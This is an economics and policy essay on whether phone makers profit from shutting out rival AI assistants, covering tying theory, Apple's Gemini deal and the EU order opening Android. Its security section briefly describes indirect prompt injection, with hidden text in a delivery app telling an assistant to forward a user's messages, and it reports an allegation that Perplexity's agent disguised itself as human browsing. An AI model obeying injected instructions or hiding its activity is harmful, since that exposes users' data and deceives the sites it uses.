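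Humane raised $230 million, some of it from Sam Altman, and aimed to sell 100,000 AI pins. It sold about 10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP*. At one point people were returning pins faster than others were buying them (Fortune, 2025), and cutting the price to $499 didn't save the product. When Humane shut down its servers in February 2025, the pins stopped working normally and the company deleted its customers' data. Buyers who remember this may expect more from the next start-up's device before they rely on it every day.

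The Rabbit R1, a small gadget meant to carry out tasks for its owner, shows that strong sales don't guarantee continued use either. It cost $199, and Rabbit sold more than 100,000 within months, according to City AM's *Rabbit R1 founder defends ‘unfinished’ AI gadget*, but buyers complained that it was slow and unfinished. In September 2024 its founder, Jesse Lyu, said that 5,000 people were using it. Press reports treated this as a daily figure and concluded that 95% of buyers had given up. Lyu later told The Verge that he had meant people using it at the same moment, in which case many more could have been using it over a day. The company has struggled anyway. Tom's Guide's *What’s next for Rabbit* reports that it had gone months without paying staff while promising new hardware for 2026.

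Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod at Apple, argues that the AI Pin, the R1 and the Limitless recording pendant all failed because they met no real need (IT之家, *“iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败*, 2026). Meta's glasses support his view. Many buyers would have bought sunglasses anyway, and they don't have to give up their phones, so the glasses only have to be worth the extra cost over an ordinary pair.

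OpenAI starts from a much stronger position than Humane or Rabbit, because more than a billion people use ChatGPT. But most of them use it on a phone they already own, often for free. A $300 speaker used for two years would have to be worth $12.50 a month more to them than the app.

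## When a device owner gains by shutting out rival assistants

OpenAI has to persuade people to buy its speaker, but Apple and Google already decide what a rival's assistant may do on nearly everyone's phone. They may not gain by keeping rivals out, because excluding a good assistant makes their phones worth less to buyers. Economists have argued since the 1950s about when a company would exclude rivals anyway.

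In an invented example, a phone costs nothing to make and is worth $100 to each buyer without an assistant. The phone maker's own assistant adds $20 of value, and a rival's adds $30. Each assistant costs $5 per user to supply, and each buyer uses only one.

### Gains from integration that exclude nobody

Integration can remove a double mark-up. When two companies sell products that people use together, each adds its own profit margin and ignores the sales the other loses because of its high price. Suppose buyers value a phone with the better assistant at anywhere from nothing to $130, spread evenly. If one company sells the phone and another sells the assistant, the two together will cost about $88, and 32% of people will buy them. A single company selling both would charge $67.50, and 48% would buy. It would earn an eighth more than the two separate companies combined, so both customers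 and shareholders would gain.

This gain is probably small for assistants because most people use them for free, so there is no second mark-up to remove. It matters more for paid subscriptions. Two separate companies can also remove a double mark-up by contract if one pays the other a fixed annual sum instead of a fee for each user.

Designing the phone and the assistant together may matter more. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) explains that phone makers differ in how much AI they want to run on the phone itself. Apple sells expensive phones with powerful chips, which can process personal data without sending it to a data centre. Makers of cheaper phones rely more on the cloud, which is somewhat slower and less private. An assistant works best on the kind of phone it was designed for, and a company that makes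 both can design them to suit each other.

If joint design raises the value of the phone maker's own assistant from $20 to $35, buyers will choose it over the rival's, and the phone maker will earn $130 per customer whether or not it allows the rival's assistant. A company whose integrated product is better therefore has little reason to exclude rivals, except perhaps to protect security or to save the cost of supporting other companies' software.

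### Why exclusion might not pay

Suppose again that buyers are identical and the phone maker's own assistant is worth $20 to them, but several other companies offer an assistant worth $30. Competition pushes the price of the better assistant down to the $5 it costs to supply, so a buyer gains $25 from it and will pay up to $125 for the phone. If the phone maker shuts these companies out, it can charge $120 for the phone with its own assistant, which leaves $115 after the $5 cost of supplying that assistant. It therefore loses $10 per customer by excluding them, which is the difference in value between the two assistants.

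If there is only one rival, it can charge up to $15, because buyers would otherwise take the phone maker's assistant at $5. The phone maker then earns $115, the same as if it had excluded the rival, even though the rival keeps the whole benefit of having a better assistant.

Lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago used this reasoning to criticize the courts' hostility to tying, in which a company sells one product only to people who also take another. *Antitrust Policy and Vertical Restraints* calls the argument by its usual name, the "single monopoly profit" theorem. Under this theorem, a monopolist can collect its profit through the price of either product, but only once.

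*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) quotes an example that Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor and later a judge, gave in 1976. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards, which cost a cent each on the open market. A computer monopolist can rent out the machine for 90 cents and let the customer buy cards anywhere. If it forces the customer to buy cards from it at 10 cents each, the cards use up the whole dollar and it has to give the machine time away. Robert Bork, another influential antitrust scholar, wrote in 1978 that perhaps no other theory of its kind had been "so thoroughly and repeatedly demolished" as the idea that tying spreads monopoly power.

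In a 2003 article on internet regulation, Joseph Farrell and Philip Weiser argued more broadly that the owner of a platform usually wants the best possible products to run on it, because they make the platform worth more. Apple's decision to put ChatGPT on the iPhone fits this view. But Farrell and Weiser also listed exceptions, and several seem to apply to phones.

### Where the argument breaks down

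The Chicago argument assumes that buyers pay for good assistants in advance, through the price of the phone. Once somebody owns the phone, its maker earns nothing more by letting in rivals that sell at cost. If it shuts them out and sells its own assistant for $20, it makes $15. It might still let rivals in if it could charge them for access, or if it feared that disappointed customers would buy a different phone next time. But it has little reason to fear that if, as the British competition authority found, people rarely switch between Apple's system and Google's.

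Whinston, an economist then at Harvard, questioned a different assumption in the Chicago models, that companies of any size could supply the second product equally cheaply. Under that assumption, nothing the monopolist did could drive them out of business. Whinston assumed instead that a rival has fixed costs, so tying can take away so many customers that the rival can no longer cover those costs and closes. He also showed that driving out the rival is unprofitable if customers need the monopolist's product for every use of the rival's, because the monopolist can then charge more for its own product when the rival's is good. It can be profitable if the rival's product has other uses.

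People also use assistants on laptops. Suppose there is one laptop user for every phone buyer, and competition from the rival keeps the phone maker's profit on laptop assistants at zero. If being shut out of the phones makes the rival close, the phone maker can sell its assistant to laptop users for $20 and make $15 on each. Excluding the rival costs at most $10 per phone, so the phone maker gains overall. This requires that the rival can't survive on laptop users alone, which could easily be true of a start-up but is hard to imagine for OpenAI.

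Whinston also found that tying worked best when the company could commit to it, for example by building the two products together. Competitors accused IBM of adding memory to its processors to shut out companies that sold add-on memory, and accused Kodak of designing a film and camera that didn't work with other makers' products. A phone maker that builds its assistant deep into the operating system makes a similar commitment, although it may also be improving the product. When tying drove out the rival in Whinston's models, prices often all rose, but the overall effect on the economy was ambiguous.

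A phone maker may also fear that a successful assistant will lead to a rival phone. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 that a monopolist might tie a second product to its first to protect its monopoly, because a company that does well in the second market may later enter the first. In the example, excluding a rival assistant costs the phone maker $10 per customer now. Suppose a rival that became popular on its phones had a one-in-four chance of later launching a phone that cut the phone maker's profit by $50 per customer. Letting the rival in would then cost the phone maker an expected $12.50 per customer, which is more than the $10 cost of exclusion.

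This describes OpenAI's position on the iPhone quite well, except that Apple has not removed ChatGPT, even while suing OpenAI over its hardware. Carlton and Waldman later commented on the economist Jean Tirole's survey of tying, and still favoured less antitrust intervention than he did.

A company with many users can also enter a neighbouring market by adding a product to what its users already have. Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne called this platform envelopment in a 2011 article. One of their examples was Microsoft's addition of a media player to Windows, which hurt RealNetworks. In the phone example, the phone maker could include its own assistant at no extra charge without blocking anyone. The rival's assistant would then be worth only $10 more to buyers than the one they already had, so the rival could charge at most $10 instead of $15, and its profit would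 fall from $10 to $5 per user.

Envelopment can also work in the other direction. OpenAI could include a ChatGPT subscription with its speaker and so use its user base to enter Apple's, Google's and Amazon's markets.

All these exceptions depend on conditions that may not hold, and tying often benefits customers. Ahlborn, Evans and Padilla, in *The antitrust economics of tying*, concluded that modern theory doesn't support near-automatic bans on tying, even though much of that theory was written to correct the Chicago school.

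### Free assistants and valuable users

So far, the phone maker and its rivals have earned money only from the prices they charge. They can also earn money from an assistant's users through advertising, commissions on purchases, and data. Suppose each user is worth $25 in this way to whichever company serves them. Since supplying an assistant costs $5, competing companies would be willing to pay people up to $20 to use theirs. But they can't easily do this, because people would take the money and not use the assistant, or have bots sign up for them. Competition therefore lowers the price to zero but no further.

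A buyer now gets an assistant they value at $30 for free and will pay $130 for an open phone. The phone maker earns $130, and the rival keeps the $20 it makes on each user. If the phone maker shuts out rivals, it sells the phone with its own assistant for $120, spends $5 to supply the assistant, and earns another $25 from the user. It then makes $140 instead of $130, so it gains by excluding rivals even though buyers end up with a worse assistant.

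| Phone maker's profit per customer | Rivals allowed | Rivals shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Users are worth nothing beyond the price they pay | $125 | $115 |
| Users are worth $25, and assistants can pay people to use them | $150 | $140 |
| Users are worth $25, and prices cannot fall below zero | $130 | $140 |
| The same, but a rival pays $20 for placement | $150 | $140 |

The second and third rows differ only because of the limit on prices. If rivals could pay people to use their assistants, the phone maker could raise the price of the phone by the same amount and collect the rivals' profits. When prices can't go below zero, rivals keep those profits, and the phone maker can get them only by taking the rivals' users.

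Choi and Jeon developed this theory in *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints* (2021), after a series of antitrust cases about free products. They show that the Chicago argument fails when prices cannot fall below zero, and that the result applies in any market where customers bring in extra revenue that competing firms can't pass back to them. Consumer AI assistants are a clear example.

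In the example, exclusion pays if a user is worth more than $15, which is the $5 cost of supply plus the $10 by which the rival's assistant is better. If the rival's assistant were worth $45 instead of $30, the phone maker would let it in and earn $145. A phone maker is therefore more likely to exclude a rival that is slightly better than its own assistant than one that is far better.

User data seems to improve AI models only modestly, so data alone probably wouldn't make users valuable enough for a phone maker to profit from shutting out rival assistants. Advertising and commissions might, because an assistant that books hotels and recommends products could earn a good deal from each user. The phone maker's motive to exclude rivals would then grow as people do more of their shopping through assistants.

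The last row of the table shows how a payment can change the phone maker's decision. The rival makes $20 per user, so it can offer up to that much for placement. If it pays more than $10, the phone maker earns more by letting it in than by excluding it. Google's payments to Apple to be the iPhone's default search engine work the same way.

Such payments don't open the phone to everybody. Suppose a start-up's assistant is worth $35 to buyers, but the start-up earns only $10 from each user and can offer $5 for placement. The phone maker would earn $140 by choosing the start-up and $150 by choosing the rival, which has a worse assistant but a better advertising business. If the phone maker has only one place to sell, the company that earns the most from its users can win it even if people would prefer a different assistant.

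If the law bans such payments and requires the phone maker to give rivals free access, the phone maker earns $130 by complying and would earn $140 if it could make their assistants useless. It therefore has a reason to give them poor access. Farrell and Weiser described a similar exception, in which a company that cannot charge freely for its platform tries to make the money on the products that run on it. Free access may still be a good rule, but regulators who impose it will have to check how well the access works.

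### Two models of AI markets

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, studies a developer that sells access to its model to app makers and also runs an app that competes with them. The developer can give the other apps slower responses or fewer features. This wins users for its own app but loses fees when app makers leave. In his model, the developer's own app gets better service than its competitors' if

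α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q.

The left side is the gain from winning users. It grows with α, the share of an app's quality that depends on the model, and with m, the developer's profit margin on its own app. The developer's app has a market share of s_U, and each competing app has a share of s. The right side is the loss of fees. It grows with p, the price of access, and with η, which measures how readily app makers leave when service gets worse. (ρ is the probability that an app maker uses the developer's model at all, and q is the quality of service it gets.)

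The model has only one developer, so it captures app makers' ability to switch to another only through η. Besanson says his results matter less where switching is easy. The formula also measures a gap in service, and part of that gap comes from the developer serving its own app better rather than serving the others worse.

Besanson then estimates the gap for several companies on a scale from 0 to 1. His illustrative figures are 0.27 for Google (the highest), 0.20 for OpenAI, and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. The Google figure cannot come from his formula, which gives at most about 0.05 with his values for Google, whatever the market shares. The ranking may still be right, but it depends more on his judgement about how many products each company owns than on the mathematics.

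The reasoning is more useful than the estimates, and it suggests that phone makers have a stronger motive to shut out rival assistants than model developers do. An assistant maker that dislikes its treatment on the iPhone can go only to Android, so η is small. Phone makers also usually earn little from a free assistant's access to the operating system, so p is small too, and the right side of the condition is almost zero. However, Besanson's model leaves out the income from selling phones, which is what restrains a phone maker in the Chicago argument.

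Besanson also describes a developer that treats app makers well until they depend on it and then worsens the service, which would be hard to prove. In early 2026 programmers complained that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and Besanson points out that an ordinary shortage of capacity would look the same from outside. He proposes sending identical requests for months through both a developer's own app and the access it sells to app makers, then comparing the results. The same test would work for assistants on a phone.

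*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) examines when integration makes users better off. In its two-period economic model, a developer licenses its AI model to a company that adapts it into a product, and a competing developer offers another AI model in the second period. The product company gets better at adapting the first developer's model as it uses it. Anything the first developer has published also makes the competitor's model easier to adapt.

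If the first developer and the product company merge, the licence fee between them disappears, so the merged company invests more in the product. In the main version of the analysis, it must also keep using its own AI model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the merger raises the partners' joint profit, users' benefits and total welfare if experience with one AI model matters a lot, and can lower all three if it matters little.

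In one numerical illustration by Xu and colleagues, if experience makes no difference, the merged company's product is twice as good as the separate companies' in the first period but less than half as good in the second, and users lose overall. Users gain only if one period's experience cuts the merged company's cost of adapting its model by slightly more than half. The researchers also find that letting the merged company use the competing model for some of its work is better for welfare than a complete ban.

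In this model, the merged company hurts its users by locking itself in rather than by attacking a rival. A phone maker that trained its own AI model and refused to use any other could hurt its users in the same way. The analysis assumes that all base models are about equally capable and that only one company makes the product, so it doesn't cover competition between phone makers.

### Apple's licence for Gemini

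Apple avoided that risk by licensing a model instead of relying on its own. On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple's next AI models would build on Gemini. According to their joint statement (Google, 2026), these models will help run features including a more personal Siri, on Apple's devices and private servers.

The companies did not publish the terms. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) had reported the price and said Apple would get a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Scott Morton cites press reports that the total could reach $5 billion and that Google will be Apple's preferred cloud provider. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a report in The Information that Apple may adjust the models itself.

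Lovejoy (2026) explains in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* that people who use the new Siri are using a Gemini-based model, but not Google's assistant. Apple controls the product and the relationship with the customer. Apple says Google doesn't get users' personal data, and Kahn and Nolan (2026) report in *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* that Apple doesn't let partners train on its users' data. Apple therefore has much of what it would gain by owning a frontier model, which counts against the claim that a company must own every layer to offer a good assistant.

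The agreement could still make Apple more inclined to exclude rival assistants, because a phone maker with a weak assistant needs its rivals and Gemini may have removed that need. Suppose a phone maker licenses a better model, which raises the value of its own assistant from $20 to $28. If users are worth nothing beyond the price they pay, exclusion now costs the phone maker $2 per customer instead of $10. If each user is worth another $25, it earns $148 by shutting rivals out, against $130 by letting them in for free. A rival would then have to pay more than $18 of its $20 profit to get in.

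Scott Morton argues that Google built its search monopoly by controlling the defaults on Android and paying Apple for the default on the iPhone, and that it may be doing the same with AI. If the agreement closes the iPhone to other assistants while Google favours Gemini on Android, rivals will have no good way to reach phone users. She wants the European Commission to investigate the agreement separately. Before the deal, Scott Morton and Dinielli had already warned in *Antitrust Enforcers Must Act Now* (2024) that putting Google's AI on Apple's devices would entrench Google's search monopoly and let it steer the development of consumer AI.

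In *Apple-Google AI Deal Brings Competition Policy Questions Into Sharper Focus*, Kshirsagar (2026), a former antitrust litigator who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that the direction of payment matters. He regards the roughly $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple for search as a payment not to compete, but Apple's payments to Google for AI as an ordinary fee for a service. He adds that Google reportedly won the AI contract partly on price, and that Apple would have had to pay more if good models were scarce. One explanation for the deal is that models are becoming commodities. Another is that Apple couldn't keep up, in which case the number of serious competitors is shrinking. He thinks both could be true.

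The direction of payment in the AI contract is weak evidence, because Apple and Google also have a search contract. Scott Morton points out that Google could raise its search payments to Apple by more than Apple pays for Gemini. If Google added $2 billion to them while Apple paid $1 billion for Gemini, Google would in effect be paying Apple $1 billion to take its model, even though the AI contract alone would make Apple look like the customer.

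The low price is ambiguous for the same reason. At $1 billion a year, it comes to less than 50 cents per Apple device. That could mean that models are cheap, or that Google wanted its model on the iPhone enough to offer a discount.

Bloomberg's *Google–Apple Gemini Deal Underscores Tech’s Antitrust Catch-22* (2026) likens the agreement to the 2016 contract that made Google the default search engine on Apple's devices, but the comparison is weak because Google apparently gets neither the data nor the customer this time. The 2016 contract sent people's searches to Google, which could learn from them and sell advertising beside them. Under the Gemini agreement, Apple's assistant answers the questions, so rivals may still lose users, but to Apple rather than Google.

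Apple also takes on a risk by relying on Google. *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (Olson, 2026) argues that dependence on a competitor gives that competitor leverage. Google sells phones and controls Android, so it has the same motive as the developer in Besanson's model to keep its best technology for itself. Apple could license a model from OpenAI or Anthropic instead, which limits this risk.

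When Apple presented the new Siri in June, it said it would not offer it on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to give rivals equal access. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports Apple's complaint that the Commission would make it give any assistant direct access to people's data without essential protections. Apple said it had proposed a gradual rollout over 18 months, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the company had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users".

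Scott Morton rejects Apple's privacy argument. She says that people who install an assistant want it to read their email and messages, that Apple could set standards for companies that get access, and that Apple has already let Google offer AI services to iPhone users. The last point is weak because, by her own account, Apple uses Gemini's parameters itself and discards the personal data afterwards, whereas a rival's assistant might send the data to the rival's servers. Her other two points are stronger. If Apple is worried about careless companies, it can exclude them and admit the rest.

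On the public evidence, Apple seems to have bought a very good model at a low price, and nobody has shown that it promised Google to keep other assistants off the iPhone. Harvard's JOLT Digest notes that the agreement may formally comply with requirements that such deals not be exclusive. Scott Morton herself accepts that outsiders can't judge its effect on competition while so few of its terms are known. An investigator could find out whether Apple is free to use other models, whether Google's search payments changed when the companies signed, and whether either company agreed to limit rival assistants. Even if the contract is harmless, Apple would still decide what rival assistants can do on an iPhone, and its own assistant is now good enough that Apple doesn't need them.

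## What Android reserves for Google's assistant, and the EU order to share it

Google has the same power over assistants on Android that Apple has on the iPhone. In the first half of 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), identified what Google's assistant, Gemini, could do on an Android phone that rivals could not. On 16 July it ordered Google to open those features to competitors. The case is the best test so far of whether companies that control devices can and will shut out rivals.

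### What an assistant needs from a phone

To be useful on a phone, an assistant must be easy to call up, have some information about what the user is doing, be able to act in other apps, and have enough of the phone's computing power to respond quickly. These needs correspond to 11 Android features in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the July decision.

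| Need | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being called up | Long press on the home button | open on top of whatever is on the screen | no |
| | Always-on wake phrase | respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | no |
| Context | Central access to apps' stored data | search the data that apps keep on the phone | yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | make suggestions unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | yes |
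| | Ambient data | receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | no |
| Acting | Structured integration | use ready-made actions that apps offer, such as "send a message" | yes |
| | Screen automation | operate an app in a hidden window by imitating taps | yes |
| | System integration | change settings such as screen brightness | yes |
| Computing | Models already on the phone | use AI models that come with Android, such as Gemini Nano | no |
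| | Its own models on the phone | run them on the same terms as Google's | no |
| | Background execution | keep working while the user does something else | no |

The last column shows where Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first. The Commission's draft, published in April, had 13 features. In the final list, proactive suggestions and links to Google's own apps are included in other features instead of being listed separately.

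According to the Commission, many of these features were almost exclusively available to Gemini. "Hey Google", for example, runs on a low-power chip that listens while the rest of the phone sleeps. Scott Morton, who analysed the draft, says that Google had closed that chip to other companies. Google also let only the phone's default assistant search the data that apps store centrally. Since a phone can have only one default assistant, giving a rival this access meant taking it away from Gemini.

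The exclusion was only partial. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who head Android security at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026) that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, and that phone makers can build a partner's assistant more deeply into their own devices. Scott Morton accepts that rivals aren't completely shut out, but thinks an ordinary app that can't do the most useful things is unlikely to succeed. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini suggests that she is wrong about today's assistants, which people mostly ask questions, but she may be right about assistants that people expect to do things for them.

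The Commission did not rule on why Google kept these features to itself. In specification proceedings, it sets out how a gatekeeper must meet an existing duty, without deciding whether the company has broken the law. Rivals were at the same disadvantage whether Google wanted to handicap them or built the features for its own product first, as most companies would.

### Ordering a pizza by voice

Suppose a father bathing his children wants to order the family's usual pizza without touching his phone. Gemini can do this on a phone that supports all the features. The low-power chip recognises "Hey Google" while the screen is off. Gemini then looks for the last order in the data the delivery app has stored on the phone. If the app offers ordering as a ready-made action, Gemini uses that. Otherwise it opens the app in a hidden window and taps through the menu.

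If he prefers ChatGPT, he has to dry his hands, unlock the phone and open the app. ChatGPT can recommend a pizzeria, but it can't look up his last order in the delivery app or press the app's buttons. It might be able to place the order if the delivery company connected its service to ChatGPT, or one of OpenAI's Dots might order on the company's website through a browser in the cloud. He would still have to pick up the phone to start.

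Under the EU order, ChatGPT could have its own wake phrase on the same chip by August 2027. If he wanted to keep "Hey Google" as well, he might have to wait until August 2028, the deadline for phones to listen for several assistants at once. ChatGPT could find his last pizza order, if he and the delivery app both allowed it, and place the new one through a ready-made action or by imitating taps. Google may require certification for all three features. Without it, ChatGPT could still respond to him from the next room, but it couldn't order the pizza.

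The delivery company might also be an obstacle. Assistants can't use ready-made actions until the app's developer offers them, and a company that wants customers to look at its menus and adverts may not bother. Screen automation doesn't need the developer's help, but developers may fight it. ICLE notes that Amazon has sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's agent got into customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. Opening Android doesn't settle whether apps must work with AI assistants.

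### The terms of the order

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. Under the July decision, Google must provide all 11 features free of charge, on Samsung's and other makers' phones as well as its own. Rivals' access must be as effective as Gemini's, and Google may not make it depend on cumbersome settings or on whether the assistant is the phone's default. When Google adds a function to one of these features, it must give rivals access at the same time as Gemini. Users decide which assistants to install and what each may access.

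Google must deliver the changes with Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest, except for listening for several wake phrases at once. The April draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of them. People whose phones never receive Android 18 will presumably have to buy a new phone to benefit, so the effect will spread slowly.

The order also does not restrict defaults. Phone makers may still install Gemini on every phone, choose the default apps and sell the default position. In the search-engine simulations, defaults influenced far more people than choice screens did, so hardly anyone might install an assistant less famous than ChatGPT, even if it had full access to Android.

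Google also has a reason to comply badly, since the access helps its own assistant's rivals. It therefore matters whether anyone can check that access is equal, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the final decision makes this harder than the draft did. The draft often required Google to provide an API, a documented connection that any developer can test. For several features, including the wake phrase, the final text requires only that rivals be able to do the same things, by whatever means Google chooses. The draft also required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, but the final text automatically requires one only for the last report on each feature. The Commission will therefore have to inspect Google's work itself instead of relying on rivals to notice problems and complain.

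Judging Google by results can catch an API that is perfectly documented but too slow to be useful. Rivals could also check the results themselves with Besanson's test of identical requests. But they have no good substitute for the progress reports, which would have shown them problems before the features reached users' phones.

### Certification by a competitor

For the five features marked in the table, Google may require assistants to meet its standards of privacy, security and integrity (integrity means, roughly, that other software doesn't compromise the operating system), but it can't add commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day should have its answer by the end of May, two months before the deadline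 for the features.

The criteria are broad, according to a Wolters Kluwer commentary. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its maker must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. Independent bodies can certify assistants too, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant based on "a consistent body of evidence" that its practices could cause users immediate harm. The commentary criticizes the decision for not specifying how strong this evidence must be. If Google suspended ChatGPT for a month over a flaw that turned out to be minor, some users would move to Gemini and never come back, even if OpenAI won its appeal.

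According to the commentary, the scheme brings back the gatekeeper's discretion, which the Commission had refused to allow Apple in March 2025. That decision, also under Article 6(7), opened iPhone features to other companies' accessories. In it, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access. It also said that the EU's legislators had considered security and data protection as grounds for restricting access and had rejected them, leaving only integrity. It ruled out trust as a ground because trust was "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control". Yet several of the new criteria for Android are in effect about whether Google can trust the developer.

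The most likely explanation, which the commentary also favours, is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk. That seems reasonable, since agents can order goods or send messages in a user's name, while the Apple decision covered functions such as pairing a headset or forwarding notifications to a watch. But Apple now has a precedent if it wants to screen rival assistants on the iPhone in the same way.

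Google complains that it has too little control. Kleidermacher and Liderman say an assistant could get its certificate from an outside body without Google's oversight. This seems to conflict with the commentary's account, in which Google approves those bodies and can revoke certificates. Kleidermacher and Liderman also say Google must let users bypass certification and grant a feature such as screen automation to any app. If so, a rival that failed certification could still reach determined users, and a fraudster could talk victims through the settings to get the same access.

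Their best point concerns ambient data, which the Commission left outside the scheme. An assistant may need a certificate to dim the screen but not to receive a continuous feed from the microphone and camera. The Commission answers that Google's rivals must meet the same conditions on consent and awareness as Google. That treats competitors equally but does little to protect someone who agrees to a request without understanding it.

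### Acting before the market tips

Scott Morton supports the order because she wants the Commission to act before the market tips, which happens when one company gets so far ahead that rivals can no longer catch up. She fears that if Google keeps other assistants from working properly on phones, they will lose the users whose requests would have helped them improve, while Gemini gets better. American and European authorities spent more than a decade on Google's search monopoly, and she thinks they largely failed because they acted after it had formed. The DMA lets the Commission set rules in advance. The Open Markets Institute, the anti-monopoly group where Radsch works, also backed the draft, but said the Commission was not using the DMA to its full potential.

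The mechanism Scott Morton describes is plausible, but evidence from search engines suggests that extra user data improves a product only modestly. She concedes that it isn't clear how, or whether, Google will try to foreclose rivals in AI. Her argument is stronger for assistants that act in apps, because a company can't learn from failed pizza orders if its assistant was never able to attempt them.

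She adds that the order could bring investment to Europe, which gets 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for the United States. Founders would know that their assistants could reach European phone users on equal terms, which no American law guarantees. But the order protects access to users in Europe wherever the assistant's maker is based, so a start-up in San Francisco has little reason to move to Paris.

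ICLE, which Google has funded, argues that the Commission has misidentified the market leader. ChatGPT had about 70% of chatbot use in the EU in April 2026, and Gemini's main advantage over it is its integration with Android and Google's other services. ICLE argues that making Google share that integration would help the leader against its challenger. It also argues that Android isn't yet an essential gateway, because people use assistants mostly on computers, and cites an estimate that Gemini had 813 million sessions on desktop computers and 369 million on mobile devices in October 2025.

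Both figures probably understate how much people use assistants on phones. The 70% comes from StatCounter, which counts the visits that chatbots send to websites, so it misses requests like asking Gemini to set an alarm or write a message. Session estimates often count website visits too, and may leave out the assistant built into Android. People may also use assistants less on phones because most assistants can do little there. Still, ICLE is right that Google doesn't lead this market and that OpenAI will probably be among the main beneficiaries of the order.

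ICLE argues more broadly that regulators can do harm by acting too early as well as too late, because they must guess how a new technology will develop. The evidence that the market is about to tip towards Google is weak, since ChatGPT leads and many people use more than one assistant. But Gemini has been gaining quickly, and if Scott Morton is right about the speed, the Commission's seven-month extension of its main deadline could matter.

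### Security, and the incentive to build

Opening a phone to agents that can control other apps creates risks that an ordinary app doesn't. The best known is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant reads. For example, a restaurant's page in a delivery app might contain invisible text telling the assistant to forward the user's recent messages to a stranger. An assistant with access to both the delivery and messaging apps could follow that instruction. Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that outsiders lack Google's incentive to protect the whole phone, and that Google should decide who gets access because it sees threats across Android. Twelve outside security specialists signed their post, though several work for companies that test and certify products and might gain business from stricter rules.

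Prompt injection threatens Gemini too, so the dispute is about who should check an assistant before it gets this access, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer. The Commission replies that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies and that certification covers the most sensitive features. It added the detailed certification scheme after critics attacked the April draft, and Kleidermacher and Liderman acknowledge progress since then.

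Apple, which expects regulators to ask the same of the iPhone, objected to the draft. Apple (2026) argues that people can't meaningfully manage a stream of consent screens from several assistants, each with lasting access to the whole phone. It proposes that rival assistants instead send requests to a trusted agent in the operating system, which would check them and carry them out. The proposal has merit because rivals would never handle the raw data. But the phone maker's agent would receive every request its competitors' users made, and could be slow or unhelpful with those that were inconvenient for the phone maker. The Commission would have to police that agent as closely as it now has to police Google's access rules.

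Another objection is that companies won't invest in features they have to share with competitors. ITIF, a Washington think tank, calls this a free-rider problem in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), and Apple makes much the same argument. Suppose a feature would cost Google $100 million to build and earn $70 million by making Android phones more attractive, plus $60 million from people who used Gemini because no other assistant had the feature. Google would build it if it could reserve the feature for Gemini, but not if it had to share it. If the feature earned $110 million by making Android phones more attractive, Google would build it either way. Nobody has measured which case is more common.

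The order applies only in the EU, so Google can still reserve features for Gemini elsewhere. It would probably build most of them anyway, then decide whether to release them in Europe. Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, warns in *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026) that Google may delay or weaken Gemini there, and points out that Apple has already kept its new Siri off European iPhones. Google has more to lose than Apple from doing this, because about 60% of Europeans with a mobile phone use Android, and a capable Gemini is a reason to choose an Android phone while Apple holds back Siri.

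### Google's appeal

Google announced on 29 September that it had challenged the order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, along with a parallel order to share search data. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports that Google also argues Android is already open to other services.

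An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court grants interim measures. Google has asked for these, but The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that its spokesperson justified the request only by the privacy risks of sharing search data. The Android order therefore appears to remain in force while the case continues. The court often takes years to decide cases like this, so unless it moves unusually fast, Google will have to change Android before the court rules.

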